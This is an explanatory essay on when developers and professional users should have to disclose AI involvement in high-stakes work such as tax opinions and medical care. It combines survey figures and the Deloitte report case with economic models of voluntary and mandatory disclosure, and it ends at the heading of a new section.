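# When developers and users should be required to disclose AI involvement in high-stakes work

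## What it means to disclose AI involvement

AI disclosure means telling the people who rely on a piece of work that AI was used to make it. Lawyers, doctors, auditors, scientists and consultants now use AI to search, summarize, draft and sometimes make decisions. Legislatures, courts, journals and professional bodies disagree about whether these professionals should have to disclose this, partly because "disclosure" can refer to several different acts.

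A tax opinion illustrates the differences. The owner of a company plans to sell a subsidiary and pays an adviser for a written opinion on how much tax will be due. The adviser has an AI system find the relevant rulings and draft the analysis, spends an afternoon editing the draft, and sends it out under the firm's name. The owner receives twelve pages of confident prose with citations, and nothing in them shows which sentences the AI wrote. Even if the owner could identify those sentences, they hired an adviser because they lack the tax knowledge to judge them. If one of the cited rulings does not exist, the owner may only find out three years later, from a government examiner.

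The case is invented, but cases like it are common. Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) draws on the institute's October and November 2025 survey of 1,514 people in law, tax, risk and government work. Among the tax and accounting respondents who already used generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request), 69% used it for tax research and 53% for tax advisory work.

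### Who discloses, and to whom

AI involvement is any use of an AI system to produce, check or decide part of a piece of work. It includes using AI to draft a tax opinion, or only to look for arithmetic errors in one. High-stakes work is work whose errors cause serious harm to health, liberty, money or public knowledge, and which the recipient cannot easily check. Disclosure matters because checking is difficult. A diner can judge soup by tasting it and has little need to know how it was made, but a company owner cannot judge a tax opinion just by reading it. The owner has to rely on facts about how the opinion was produced, such as who wrote it, what training they had and how much care they took. AI involvement is another such fact, and it makes the others harder to infer, because a long, fluent opinion with citations used to be decent evidence that someone had spent days researching it.

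Disclosure involves three parties. The developer is the firm that builds or supplies the AI system (the "provider" in EU law). The user is the person or firm that uses the system to do work for others (the "deployer" in EU law), here the adviser and the adviser's firm. The recipient is whoever relies on the work, such as a client, patient, judge, investor, editor or reader.

A disclosure rule that binds only developers or only users will leave out information, because each knows things the other does not. In June 2026 the Office of Professional Responsibility at the IRS, the US tax authority, issued an alert on AI to the professionals it regulates, which Bramwell (2026) reprinted in *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals*. According to the office, "virtually all professional tax firms use some form of AI", and some do so unknowingly because AI is now built into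 ordinary research databases and document review software. An adviser may not know that a language model summarized the search results unless the developer makes that visible. The developer, in turn, does not know whether the adviser read the rulings or pasted the summary straight into the opinion.

The user is often a firm with many employees, and the firm may also not know when they use AI. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey, 34% of professionals said they used AI tools that their organization had not approved and could not see. The share was 41% among those who thought their organization was moving too slowly on AI. Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026), which reports these figures, notes that some of the survey's findings line up closely with how Thomson Reuters markets its own legal AI products. Even if the true rates were half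 as high, a managing partner could not safely promise a client that no one had used AI on the file.

Employees have to disclose AI use inside a firm before the firm can disclose it to anyone outside. *Why Companies Should Consider Requiring Internal Disclosure of AI Use* (Chandrasekhar, Gesser et al., 2026) notes that many organizations make employees check AI output for accuracy but let them pass it on without saying where it came from. It suggests that companies require a statement when AI generated a substantial portion of a document that may influence a decision and whose errors would matter, and that the employee mark which parts relied on AI. The statement is more useful to some recipients than others. A supervising partner who learns that AI found the rulings can read them, while the company owner can do little more than ask questions or negotiate the bill.

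### Disclosing the tool, vouching for the result, paying for the error

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report that it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte for about $290,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told journalists that it was full of fabricated references. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. In a corrected version published in early October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service (Fortune, 2025). It also wrote that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations, and so vouched for the result, whatever had produced the text. Deloitte bore some of the liability for the errors by refunding part of its fee, as Fortune (2025) noted in a later article.

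Deloitte did all of this over one document, but any of these acts can occur without the others. A user who writes "AI drafted this and nobody has reviewed it" discloses AI use without vouching for the work. A partner who signs a memo vouches for it without mentioning software. An insurer can pay for an error that nobody explained. A rule can also require one of these acts without the others. A disclosure mandate is a rule, with or without penalties, that requires someone to reveal a fact. Voluntary disclosure is revealing a fact when no rule requires it. A verification duty is a duty to check the work and vouch for it, whatever tool produced it.

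The IRS office mainly emphasizes verification. Under its alert, a practitioner must thoroughly review everything AI has drafted, including the facts, citations and calculations, before a client or the IRS receives it. The standard is stricter for written advice. The practitioner should open and read the cited cases and treat the AI's text as a starting point, and relying on a system whose logic is opaque may itself be unreasonable. The alert asks practitioners to tell clients about AI only in a passage on fees, which says an adviser who saves ten hours by using AI should disclose the AI activities and credit the client for the savings. Under this approach, the company owner has a stronger claim to a checked opinion than to know what drafted it.

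Accountants objected to the part about fees. The Tax Adviser's *AICPA seeks IRS clarity on AI guidelines, CPA fees* sets out the complaint of the AICPA, their American professional body, that software, training and oversight cost money, that many firms price by value instead of by the hour, and that the accountant is still liable for the return. Economists call what worries the AICPA's members here a proprietary cost, which is the loss a discloser suffers because rivals, clients or others use the revealed fact, as when a client hears "AI" and asks for a discount on good work. A disclosure penalty is the drop in trust, price or rating that follows when someone admits to using AI, because recipients think less of the work itself. Either gives a user reason not to disclose. They also give incumbents, meaning established firms or professions whose reputation or market position a disclosure rule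 could change, a stake in how the rule is written.

Doctors similarly prefer to settle liability first. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), US physicians ranked seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Clear liability rules ranked highest, with an average rank of 3.0, and extra requirements to disclose AI use to patients ranked last, at 4.8. Physicians would have to make these disclosures, so the ranking is better evidence of what users want than of what patients need.

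Still, there is a serious argument for the doctors' view. The recipient wants correct work, and if someone competent has checked it and will take responsibility for mistakes, the tool hardly matters. A New Zealand corporate lawyer told Thomson Reuters Institute much the same, trusting outside firms to "stand behind their advice wherever it comes from".

Recipients cannot verify the checking any more easily than the work itself, and "We reviewed this thoroughly" is easy to write. Liability is limited too, because it applies only after someone finds the error. In the Australian case an outside academic found it, but most tax opinions never get a reader like that. Disclosing the tool might help by telling someone where to look for errors.

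Liability can also fall on the wrong party. According to the Bloomberg Government opinion piece *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026), accounting software companies advertise AI tools to taxpayers but leave their customers to answer for the mistakes. If that is right, users bear the loss even though they cannot inspect the system, and the developer, who could improve it, has less reason to. In that market, a developer's duty to disclose known weaknesses to users would matter more than any label on the finished return.

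### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

The simplest mandate would have the adviser print "AI used" on the opinion. How much the owner would learn from that depends on how common AI use is, and the figures vary with the question. In Thomson Reuters Institute's survey, 40% of respondents said their organization used generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier, and more than half personally used public tools such as ChatGPT. (The institute screened out people unfamiliar with AI, which probably pushes these numbers up.) A few months later, in March and April 2026, Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,816 professionals in 62 countries for its *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026). Insightful Accountant's *Firms Not Ready for AI, the Costs of Falling Behind* reports that 74% of them used AI tools every week. If the AI inside research databases counts, as it does for the IRS office, nearly everyone uses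 AI.

An "AI used" label does little to change a reader's estimate of the risk of error when most work involves AI. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90% of tax opinions involve AI, and that 6% of those contain a serious error, compared with 4% of the others. A client who knows only these averages should put the risk for any one opinion at 5.8%. Seeing "AI used" on the cover raises that estimate to 6.0%. In general, the label changes the estimate by (1 − p)(e₁ − e₀), where p is the share of work that involves AI and e₁ and e₀ are the error rates with and without it. As p nears one, the change nears zero, even if AI makes a large difference to quality.

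AI-assisted opinions can also be split by whether anyone checked them. If one in five goes unchecked, and 20% of the unchecked ones contain a serious error against 2.5% of the checked ones, the average is still 6%. A client who learns only that AI was used should raise their estimate of the chance of a serious error from 5.8% to 6%, while one who learns that the opinion was AI-drafted and unchecked should raise it to 20%.

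The calculation assumes a client who already knows how common AI is, but many clients do not know whether even their own advisers use it. When Thomson Reuters Institute asked whether outside firms used AI on their work, 60% of corporate tax respondents and 67% of corporate legal respondents said they did not know. For a client who had assumed an opinion was purely human, a bare "yes" is new information, at least the first time. It also matters to a client concerned about confidentiality, since the owner may care that details of the sale went into an outside system, however accurate the result. But clients who ask seldom get even a plain "yes". A British corporate tax director described the replies as "Yes, no, well sometimes... we don't know."

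A recipient who learns only that AI was used also cannot tell whether that is good or bad. In the same survey, 74% of corporate tax respondents wanted their outside firms to use AI.

The same problem is more serious in medicine, where a patient who reads "your doctor uses AI" cannot tell whether AI tidied a discharge letter or gave an opinion on a scan. The American Medical Association reported that 81% of physicians had "any awareness or use" of AI in their practice, but 72% actually used at least one application in their work. They used it for very different tasks: 39% to summarize research and standards of care, 28% to summarize patients' charts, and 17% to assist with diagnosis.

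A full disclosure would therefore have to state which task AI did, how much of the product came from it, and whether a person checked it. Actual disclosures often name only the tool. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*, a commentary for tax professionals on the IRS alert, ends with the line "Prepared with assistance from NotebookLM". Readers can't tell from this whether the software proposed a title or wrote the legal analysis.

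*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) uses short and long disclosures in an experiment with news articles. One of the short ones reads "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The longer ones name the stages at which AI helped, add that human editors reviewed the article, and give an address for reporting errors. Much of that extra text assures readers that the article is reliable. An equivalent disclosure for the tax opinion, which the owner could use, might state that an AI system located the rulings and drafted the analysis, that a named partner read every ruling cited, and that the firm is responsible for the whole opinion.

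People also disagree about which uses deserve a mention. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 participants imagined situations and assigned them the role of reader or writer. Readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. Participants also thought it more necessary when the writer could not have produced the text without AI, and when AI text went directly into the final version. The writer's effort made no significant difference. When the writer let the AI take the lead, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. If professionals think the same way, an adviser who lets AI take the lead will feel less obliged to mention it, even though the owner will have a stronger wish to know.

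### The kinds of evidence

Several bodies of evidence bear on when a mandate would help, and each has a blind spot.

- Economic theory works out when someone who holds private information will reveal it without a rule. Its best-known result is unraveling, in which the best reveal, then the next best, until silence marks only the worst. A model can identify the conditions this needs, but not whether tax advisers meet them.
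- Securities law, audit rules, food labels and conflict-of-interest statements supply real mandates with real consequences. Many of them cover facts that an outsider can measure, such as the calories in a burger, and an outsider can seldom measure how much of a memo came from a machine.
- Experiments can hold a text fixed and vary only the statement about AI, which makes them the cleanest test of the disclosure penalty. Participants usually have little at stake. Prajod and colleagues had 40 people reading short articles from a fictional news outlet, a long way from a patient choosing surgery.
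- Records from journals, freelance platforms and online markets show what people declare when their own income or reputation is on the line. An absent declaration can mean no AI or concealed AI, and separating the two takes an independent estimate of actual use.
- Statutes, court orders and professional rules establish who owes what to whom. They are poor evidence of whether anyone complies.

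## When voluntary disclosure becomes complete and when it stops short

A disclosure mandate has an effect only if people would otherwise keep quiet. Under the right conditions, nearly everyone reveals what they know without a rule, because buyers read silence as bad news. Economists call this "unraveling," a name that Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace to a labor-market example W. Kip Viscusi gave in 1978. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the general argument in 1981.

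### Ten advisers

Suppose ten tax advisers do work of quality 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and a client pays an adviser an amount equal to the quality the client expects. Each adviser knows their own score and can prove it for free, perhaps with an audited record of errors. Advisers can't lie about the score, but they can withhold it.

If all ten advisers keep their scores private, the client cannot tell them apart and offers each the average, 55. The five advisers who score 60 or more would earn more by showing their scores, so they do. Only the advisers from 10 to 50 are then silent, and a client who realizes this will offer each of them their average, 30. The advisers at 40 and 50 then do better by revealing too, and the same process repeats among those still silent.

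| Advisers still silent | Client's offer to a silent adviser | Who reveals next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 55 | 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 |
| 10 to 50 | 30 | 40 and 50 |
| 10, 20 and 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 and 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | nobody |

An adviser whose score equals the offer gains nothing by revealing it, so they wait a round. The rounds are only an aid to reasoning. A client who can work through the rounds in advance will offer 10 to any adviser who stays silent from the start, and nine advisers will reveal their scores immediately.

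Smith proves the general case by contradiction in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford course slides. An adviser of quality x reveals it when x is above P, the price clients pay a silent adviser, so everyone who stays silent has x at or below P. Clients who reason correctly pay a silent adviser the average quality of that group, which means P = E[x | x ≤ P]. But if any silent adviser is below P, the group's average is also below P, and the equation cannot hold. It holds only if every silent adviser has the lowest possible quality. That outcome is stable because once clients pay the minimum for silence, no adviser gains by hiding.

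Vague but true statements invite the same suspicion as silence. In Grossman's and Milgrom's versions, an adviser may say "my score is at least 40" only if that is true. The client wonders why the adviser didn't give the exact score and concludes that it is 40. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A buyer who reasons like the clients above will wonder which charts the salesman chose not to show. By the same logic, a client who reads "AI assisted with parts of this opinion" should assume that AI wrote nearly all of it and nobody checked. Few clients reason this way, so the assumptions need a closer look.

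### What the argument takes for granted

The ten advisers reveal everything because the example assumes all of the following:

- Revealing is free.
- Whatever an adviser reveals is true.
- Clients know that every adviser holds the fact.
- Clients notice silence, understand what the others reveal, and know the range of quality on offer, so they can work out the averages.
- Everyone agrees on which facts are good news and which are bad.

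Dranove and Jin break the same conditions into eight assumptions. One is that rival sellers do not act strategically toward one another. Smith adds the assumption that the seller cares only about the price.

The argument fails fastest if disclosures can be false. If advisers could lie without penalty, all ten would claim 100, clients would ignore the claims, and the offer would go back to 55. Smith mentions that auditors, certifiers and the threat of litigation can keep disclosures honest, but these work unevenly for AI. An adviser who used AI can show a client the prompts and the first draft, while an adviser who used none has nothing similar to show. Unraveling has to begin with whoever has the best news, so if clients think AI makes work worse, it has to begin with the non-users, who are least able to prove their claim. A penalty for false "no AI" statements would therefore help them even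 if no rule required anyone to make a statement.

Non-users could also pay an outside certifier to vouch for them, but certification has its own problems. Dranove and Jin point out that bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which gives the agencies a motive to be generous. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that costly certification can lower overall welfare even though it gives buyers better information. Once some good producers have certificates, buyers think less of everyone without one, which can push some high-quality producers out of the market.

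### When revealing costs something

Several economists, among them Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983, asked what happens when a seller has to pay to reveal. Let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let revealing cost an adviser a fixed amount c. Smith's slides define the threshold T as the quality at which an adviser does equally well either way:

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

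An adviser at the threshold quality T keeps T − c after revealing. Clients pay a silent adviser the average quality of everyone below T, which is T/2 if quality is spread evenly from 0. The two amounts are equal at the threshold, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c. Advisers below 2c stay silent, and clients pay them c.

If c, the cost of proving quality, is 0.1, the bottom fifth of advisers stay silent. An adviser of quality 0.15 would keep only 0.05 after proving it, but would earn 0.1 by staying silent. If c is 0.25, half of advisers stay silent. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses, because even the best adviser would net no more than the average, which they could earn by staying silent.

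Clients in this model correctly infer from silence that an adviser is somewhere below 2c, and on average they pay the right price. But they can't tell an adviser at 0.02 from one at 0.18, and in high-stakes work that difference may be what matters.

Advisers as a group lose from being able to disclose. Disclosure only moves money from worse advisers to better ones, so the average price stays at 0.5, but each adviser who discloses pays c. When c is 0.1, four-fifths of advisers disclose, at an average cost of 0.08 across the whole group. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose, if it could. A professional body therefore has a reason to discourage members from advertising how they work, even if it has no wish to mislead clients.

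The threshold also depends on how precisely the disclosed fact indicates quality. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarizes two of Verrecchia's results, that the threshold rises with the cost of disclosure and that it falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does the firm more damage. A bare "AI used" label is imprecise, so users lose little by not disclosing AI use, and even a modest cost can keep a large share of them silent.

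The disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model can be a proprietary cost, and Smith raises the common criticism that the model assumes this cost is the same for good news and bad. An adviser who has cut research time by 80% probably has more to lose by disclosing it than one who has cut it by 5%, because clients will want a bigger discount and rivals will study the method more closely.

When the cost of disclosure depends on the news, different firms stay silent. According to Smith, the most important condition may be whether good news for the firm is also good news for its competitors. If a firm's progress discourages rivals, the firm has two reasons to announce it, and unraveling goes ahead. If the news shows that the whole market is profitable, announcing it may attract new competitors. In a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, an established firm may hide good news to keep a newcomer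 out, mainly when the newcomer is pessimistic about the market or would find entry expensive. Alfred Wagenhofer, also in 1990, found outcomes in which a firm reveals only middling news, because the worst news is embarrassing and the best provokes a reaction. Under those conditions, a client cannot conclude from an adviser's silence that the adviser is bad.

Some company behavior fits the cost explanation. Smith cites research showing that firms often redact contracts they have to file with the US securities regulator, and that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, places and dates. In both cases outsiders know that the information exists, so doubt about whether the companies have it cannot explain why they withhold it.

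### When silence might be ignorance

Ronald Dye (1985) and later Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988) kept disclosure free and instead assumed that some sellers lack the information and cannot prove that they lack it.

Take 100 advisers with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose 75 of them know their own quality and the other 25 have never measured it. The 25 have to stay silent, and on average their quality is 0.5. An informed adviser with a low score can hide among them. Smith's condition for the threshold is again that the adviser at T does equally well by revealing or keeping quiet. With p as the share who don't know, it works out as:

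T = [p × ½ + (1 − p) × T × T/2] / [p + (1 − p) × T]

The numerator adds up the quality of the uninformed advisers and of the informed advisers who stay silent, and the denominator is the number of advisers in both groups. With p = ¼, the equation simplifies to 3T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = ⅓. Of the 75 informed advisers, the 25 whose quality is below ⅓ stay silent, as do the 25 uninformed advisers. The uninformed have an average quality of ½ and the silent informed advisers an average of ⅙, so the average for the whole silent group is ⅓, which is the price clients pay a silent adviser.

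So a third of the advisers who know their quality hide it, and they make up half of all silent advisers. The other half, who don't know their quality, earn ⅓ instead of the ½ they would earn if clients could identify them.

If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a share p of advisers lack the information, informed advisers stay silent when their quality is below T = √p / (1 + √p). If only 1% of advisers lack the information, about 9% of the informed stay silent, and they make up roughly nine in ten of the silent group. Clients are suspicious and pay only 0.09 for a silent adviser, but the worst advisers are worth less than that, so they still gain by hiding.

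A sole practitioner who typed the prompt can't convincingly claim not to know that AI was involved. A firm can, because a managing partner who says nothing to clients may be hiding something or may not know what staff and software are doing. That claim would be less plausible if developers made AI use visible to the firm and clients knew that they did. In a toy model with free and truthful disclosure, cutting the probability that a firm doesn't know from 25% to 1% cuts the share of informed firms that stay silent from 33% to 9%, with no duty on users. This is still a reason to bind developers first, because a user who plainly knows has less to gain from silence.

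Smith shows that if quality in the model is normally distributed, the share of sellers who disclose does not depend on average quality or on how widely quality varies. Clients already know the average and adjust for it. So if auditors declared AI more often than lawyers did, the model would suggest that a smaller share of auditors than of lawyers could plausibly claim not to know. It would give no reason to think that auditors did better work.

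People often volunteer bad news, and neither ignorance nor a cost of disclosure explains why. Smith cites a 2020 study by Jeremy Bertomeu, Iván Marinovic and Paul Ma, who found that voluntary disclosure models cannot account for how often companies forecast bad results. Sellers in the models care only about today's price. A real manager may want a reputation for candor or worry about a lawsuit from investors who learn the truth later. An adviser who expects the client to find out about the AI has similar reasons to mention it first.

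### Clients who miss the silence or can't read the answer

Unraveling requires clients to notice when an adviser discloses nothing. Suppose disclosure is free and every adviser knows their quality, again spread evenly from 0 to 1, but half of all clients are inattentive and assume that a silent adviser is average. These clients pay a silent adviser ½, while the others reason correctly and pay T/2. If advisers serve both kinds equally, the threshold satisfies T = ½ × ½ + ½ × T/2, which gives T = one third. Having half of clients inattentive therefore protects bad advisers as much as having a quarter of advisers ignorant of their quality. If only a tenth of clients are inattentive, about 9% of advisers can still hide.

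When advisers might be silent out of ignorance, clients are uncertain about quality but pay a fair price on average, whereas inattentive clients overpay. In the example, they pay 0.5 for silent advisers whose average quality is about 0.17. Dranove and Jin suggest that a similar problem keeps hospitals from publicizing their quality scores, since patients may stubbornly believe that their own hospital is above average. Researchers have used laboratory games to test how skeptical people are of silence.

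Voluntary disclosure can stop short even when customers pay attention, because they may not understand what they are told. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, Fishman and Hagerty (2003) assume that only some customers understand what a seller discloses. If too few do, sellers may not disclose at all. A mandate then benefits the customers who understand, makes no difference to those who don't, and harms the seller. Fishman and Hagerty conclude that we should expect to find mandates in markets where product information is relatively hard to understand.

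This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for compulsory disclosure in professional work, since such work is high-stakes partly because it is hard to check. But if the result carries over, a rule requiring a tax adviser to explain which parts of an opinion AI drafted would help a corporate tax department and do nothing for a company owner selling a subsidiary. Legislators usually defend such rules as protection for people like the owner, who would benefit more if someone who understood the disclosure acted on it, such as an insurer that charged careless firms higher premiums.

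*Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) presents a related model, in which a single firm's product may have a bad side effect that some customers have never thought about. The more unaware customers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose, because disclosure would alert them. Better targeting makes disclosure more likely, since the firm can then inform customers who already suspect a problem without alerting the rest. An advisory firm could behave the same way, answering a general counsel's questionnaire on AI in detail but never raising the subject with smaller clients. Surveys of corporate clients would then overstate how much other clients are told.

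### News that some clients like and others dislike

The ten advisers and their clients all agreed that 100 is better than 10, but some clients want their advisers to use AI and others would rather they didn't.

Suppose half of clients would pay 60 for AI-assisted work and 40 for work done without AI, and the other half would pay the reverse. Half of advisers use AI. If no adviser discloses, every client pays 50. An adviser who discloses, whether or not they use AI, gets 60 from one half of clients and 40 from the other, which still averages 50. Clients don't agree on which kind of adviser is worse, so they can't infer from silence that an adviser is the worse kind, and no adviser gains by being the first to disclose.

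The result changes if the adviser has time for only half the clients. Disclosure then attracts those who will pay 60, and the adviser can do without the others. Disagreement about AI could therefore lead busy specialists to disclose more than firms that need every client. Celik (2011), in *Information Unraveling Revisited*, analyzes a seller who knows which variety of a good they have and a buyer who privately knows which variety they want. How much the seller reveals depends on the buyer's preferences, even though neither variety is better in itself.

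Competition can also discourage good sellers from disclosing their quality. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when customers have different tastes and products differ in several ways, a firm may choose not to reveal its quality even when disclosure is free, whether that quality is high or low. Better-informed customers switch more readily, which forces prices down. Two consultancies that both use AI well may therefore prefer not to disclose it, so that clients choose based on long relationships.

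Firms in an industry can also share a reason to stay silent. Dranove and Jin, following Milgrom and John Roberts, give the example of cigarettes. A manufacturer with a less harmful brand could have advertised this, but doing so would have drawn attention to how harmful all cigarettes were and reduced demand for the whole industry. Likewise, the first accounting firm to advertise that only 2% of its AI-drafted opinions contain a serious error would be telling many clients for the first time that AI drafts the opinions they receive.

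### Whether to compel disclosure

Each failure gives a government some reason to step in, but people's silence alone does not show that a mandate would improve matters. Two American law review articles from 1984 on what companies should have to tell investors set out the main positions.

John Coffee argued in *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System* that information is a public good. Whoever finds it can't stop others from using it, so the market produces too little. Researchers also often duplicate each other's work. If ten clients each spend $1,000 investigating the same adviser, they spend $10,000 on something the adviser could have told them all in a few emails. Coffee also doubted that companies would disclose enough voluntarily, because the managers who decide what to reveal have interests of their own. Similarly, an employee who used an unapproved AI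 tool has a personal reason to keep quiet, even if the firm would gain by being open.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel were more skeptical of mandates in *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors*. They argued that a company seeking investors' money already has a reason to disclose, because investors are suspicious of silence. A rule against fraud, together with auditors and underwriters who have reputations to protect, can make the company's statements believable. A regulator doesn't know how much disclosure is worth paying for, and a mandate sets the same requirement for every firm. They accepted that some benefits of disclosure go to outsiders. For example, a company's figures help investors value its rivals, and the company receives nothing for that.

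Much of the disagreement depends on what the cost of disclosure consists of. In the earlier example with c at 0.1, a mandate makes the bottom fifth of advisers disclose too, which adds a cost of 0.02 averaged across the market. If c is staff time and paperwork, that cost uses up real resources. Dranove and Jin report Jovanovic's result that when costs are the only reason for silence, mandatory disclosure is socially excessive. If c is a discount that clients demand once they know, the client gains exactly what the adviser loses, and society is no poorer. The adviser has the same incentive to stay quiet in both cases. The American accountants who objected to the IRS alert had both kinds of cost in mind.

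Even a disclosure mandate that costs nothing is worthwhile only if it changes what somebody does. If clients hire the same advisers and advisers work the same way, the information only shifts money from bad advisers to good ones. According to Dranove and Jin, real gains come when consumers find products that suit them better, sellers improve, or the worst sellers leave. A patient who learns about AI after the operation can no longer choose differently, so the value of a disclosure depends on its timing as well as its content.

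Mandates can also change sellers' behavior for the worse. Dranove and Jin note that hospital report cards have encouraged some providers to avoid the sickest patients. A rule covering one aspect of quality may also lead firms to invest in that aspect and cut back on others. If advisers had to declare AI use but not whether they had checked its output, one might drop a useful tool and still cite rulings without opening them. In a model of a seller whose past trades reveal something about the asset, Aghamolla and Matsuno (2026) find that letting the seller withhold bad news can increase welfare, because compulsory disclosure leads to more wasteful signaling and less efficient trade.

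Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue, in *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, offer a compromise that seems well suited to professional work. In their model, the efficient policy requires firms to disclose only news below a certain threshold. Firms with very good news volunteer it, and those in the middle say nothing. A rule like this would require a firm to tell the client if nobody had reviewed an AI draft. A firm whose partner had read every cited ruling could choose whether to say so. Most work would carry no label, so readers would have more reason to notice the labels they saw.

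Any such rule also depends on punishing people who break it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022) summarizes a model by legal scholars in which, unexpectedly, strong enforcement makes companies want mandatory disclosure more. That makes sense if honest firms gain when a regulator catches dishonest ones.

### Reasons not to find out

The strongest objection to mandates is that when learning about quality is expensive, people who must disclose whatever they learn may choose not to learn it. Dranove and Jin credit this argument to Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite (1985) and to Steven Shavell (1994). They give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the findings.

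Suppose the advisers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, but this time no adviser knows their own quality until they pay k for a test. Clients can't see who has taken the test. At first nobody has, so every adviser earns 0.5, the average quality.

When disclosure is voluntary, an adviser can take the test and reveal a good score or hide a bad one. Half of all advisers have a score above 0.5, and revealing it raises their price by 0.25 on average. A score below 0.5 stays hidden and leaves the price unchanged. The expected gain is 0.125, so testing pays whenever k is less than that. Other advisers see the same opportunity, so clients become more suspicious of silence and learn a good deal.

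Under a strict mandate, an adviser who takes the test has to report the result whatever it is. The expected price is 0.5 with or without the test, so an adviser who tests is worse off by k on average, and nobody tests if k is positive. Clients take silence to mean the adviser doesn't know, because an adviser who knew would have had to report the result. Everyone complies with the mandate, but clients know less than they would without it.

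Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that mandatory disclosure is better for consumers given what firms already know. But firms learn more about product risks when they can keep bad results to themselves, which could make voluntary disclosure better overall. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, add a regulator who may catch and fine a firm that conceals its findings. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also leads firms to gather less information.

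A duty to disclose can discourage people from learning the facts they would have to disclose, and how serious this problem is for AI depends on which fact the rule covers. A duty to disclose use would discourage little research, because users don't need an expensive study to know that they pasted an AI summary into a memo. But a firm that doesn't know how its staff use AI would have a reason not to ask them. A duty to disclose error rates could discourage more research. A law firm that measures how often its AI system invents citations might have to give the result to every client, and a developer that tests a medical system on rare diseases may find weaknesses that it would have to publish.

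A disclosure rule can remove a firm's incentive to stay ignorant by requiring it to run the tests as well as disclose the results, so that not testing is itself a violation. But somebody has to decide which tests to require, and small firms have to pay for them. A duty to verify has the same advantage for individual pieces of work, because a professional who has to check every citation can't escape the duty by choosing not to look.

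### Why established firms may fight a mandate or ask for one

A disclosure rule affects some users more than others. Clients can already judge an incumbent by reputation, which serves much of the purpose of disclosure. Dranove and Jin list brands and experience as the most common ways buyers judge quality. Warranties could be another, but they are uncommon in professional services because clients have trouble judging quality even after receiving the service. A client choosing a tax adviser therefore relies heavily on reputation.

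Suppose an old firm does work of quality 70, and everybody knows it. The ten advisers from the first example are new, and nobody can tell them apart, so clients expect 55 from each. Every client who wants the best available work goes to the old firm. If the newcomers can prove their scores, those at 80, 90 and 100 all beat the old firm, even though neither its work nor what clients know about it has changed. Dranove and Jin give real examples of information about quality helping newcomers and hurting an established brand. Conventional wisdom has it that strong reviews in *Consumer Reports*, an American product-testing magazine, were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in the United States in the 1970s, while Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* hurt Chevrolet.

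New firms that do good work would disclose voluntarily if clients could trust their claims. A mandate adds a standard format, which lets clients compare firms, and penalties that make the claims believable. A well-known firm has reason to resist both, even if its own work is excellent. A firm with more clients than it can handle also has little to gain from them. Dranove and Jin use such capacity limits to explain why some teaching hospitals have been reluctant to embrace report cards. Incumbents also have a political advantage. Dranove and Jin note James Q. Wilson's argument that disclosure laws are hard to pass because the benefits are spread over millions of consumers, while a few highly motivated sellers bear the costs.

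Other incumbents have good reason to support a mandate. Suppose keeping records of AI use and having them audited costs any firm $50,000 a year. A firm that writes 1,000 opinions a year pays $50 for each, and one that writes 25 pays $2,000. Easterbrook and Fischel made this point about securities law, where compliance costs weigh much less on large companies. A big firm could dislike the paperwork and still benefit, because some of its small rivals would close or stop using AI.

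One abstract of Fishman and Hagerty's 2003 article allows that a disclosure mandate may benefit firms as well as customers, in which case firms would have a motive to lobby for it. *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions* goes further and treats producers' interests in disclosure as aligned with overall welfare, so producers should disclose without much compulsion. Minimum standards have the opposite effect in that model because they reduce the supply of skill. On this view, a profession that asked for a license to use AI would deserve more suspicion than one that asked for a duty to disclose it.

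Whether a particular incumbent supports or opposes a disclosure rule should therefore depend heavily on how the rule is written. A line on the cover page saying whether a partner checked the AI's work costs a sole practitioner almost nothing, and it gives the client a reason to ask a famous firm whether its partners do the same. A requirement for annual third-party audits would favor the famous firm, and its partners may well argue that the audits protect the public.

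## Models of declaring or hiding AI use

In the unraveling example, all ten advisers could prove their scores, and their clients agreed on which scores were better. Neither condition holds for AI use, because people who don't use AI can hardly prove it, and clients disagree about whether using it is good.

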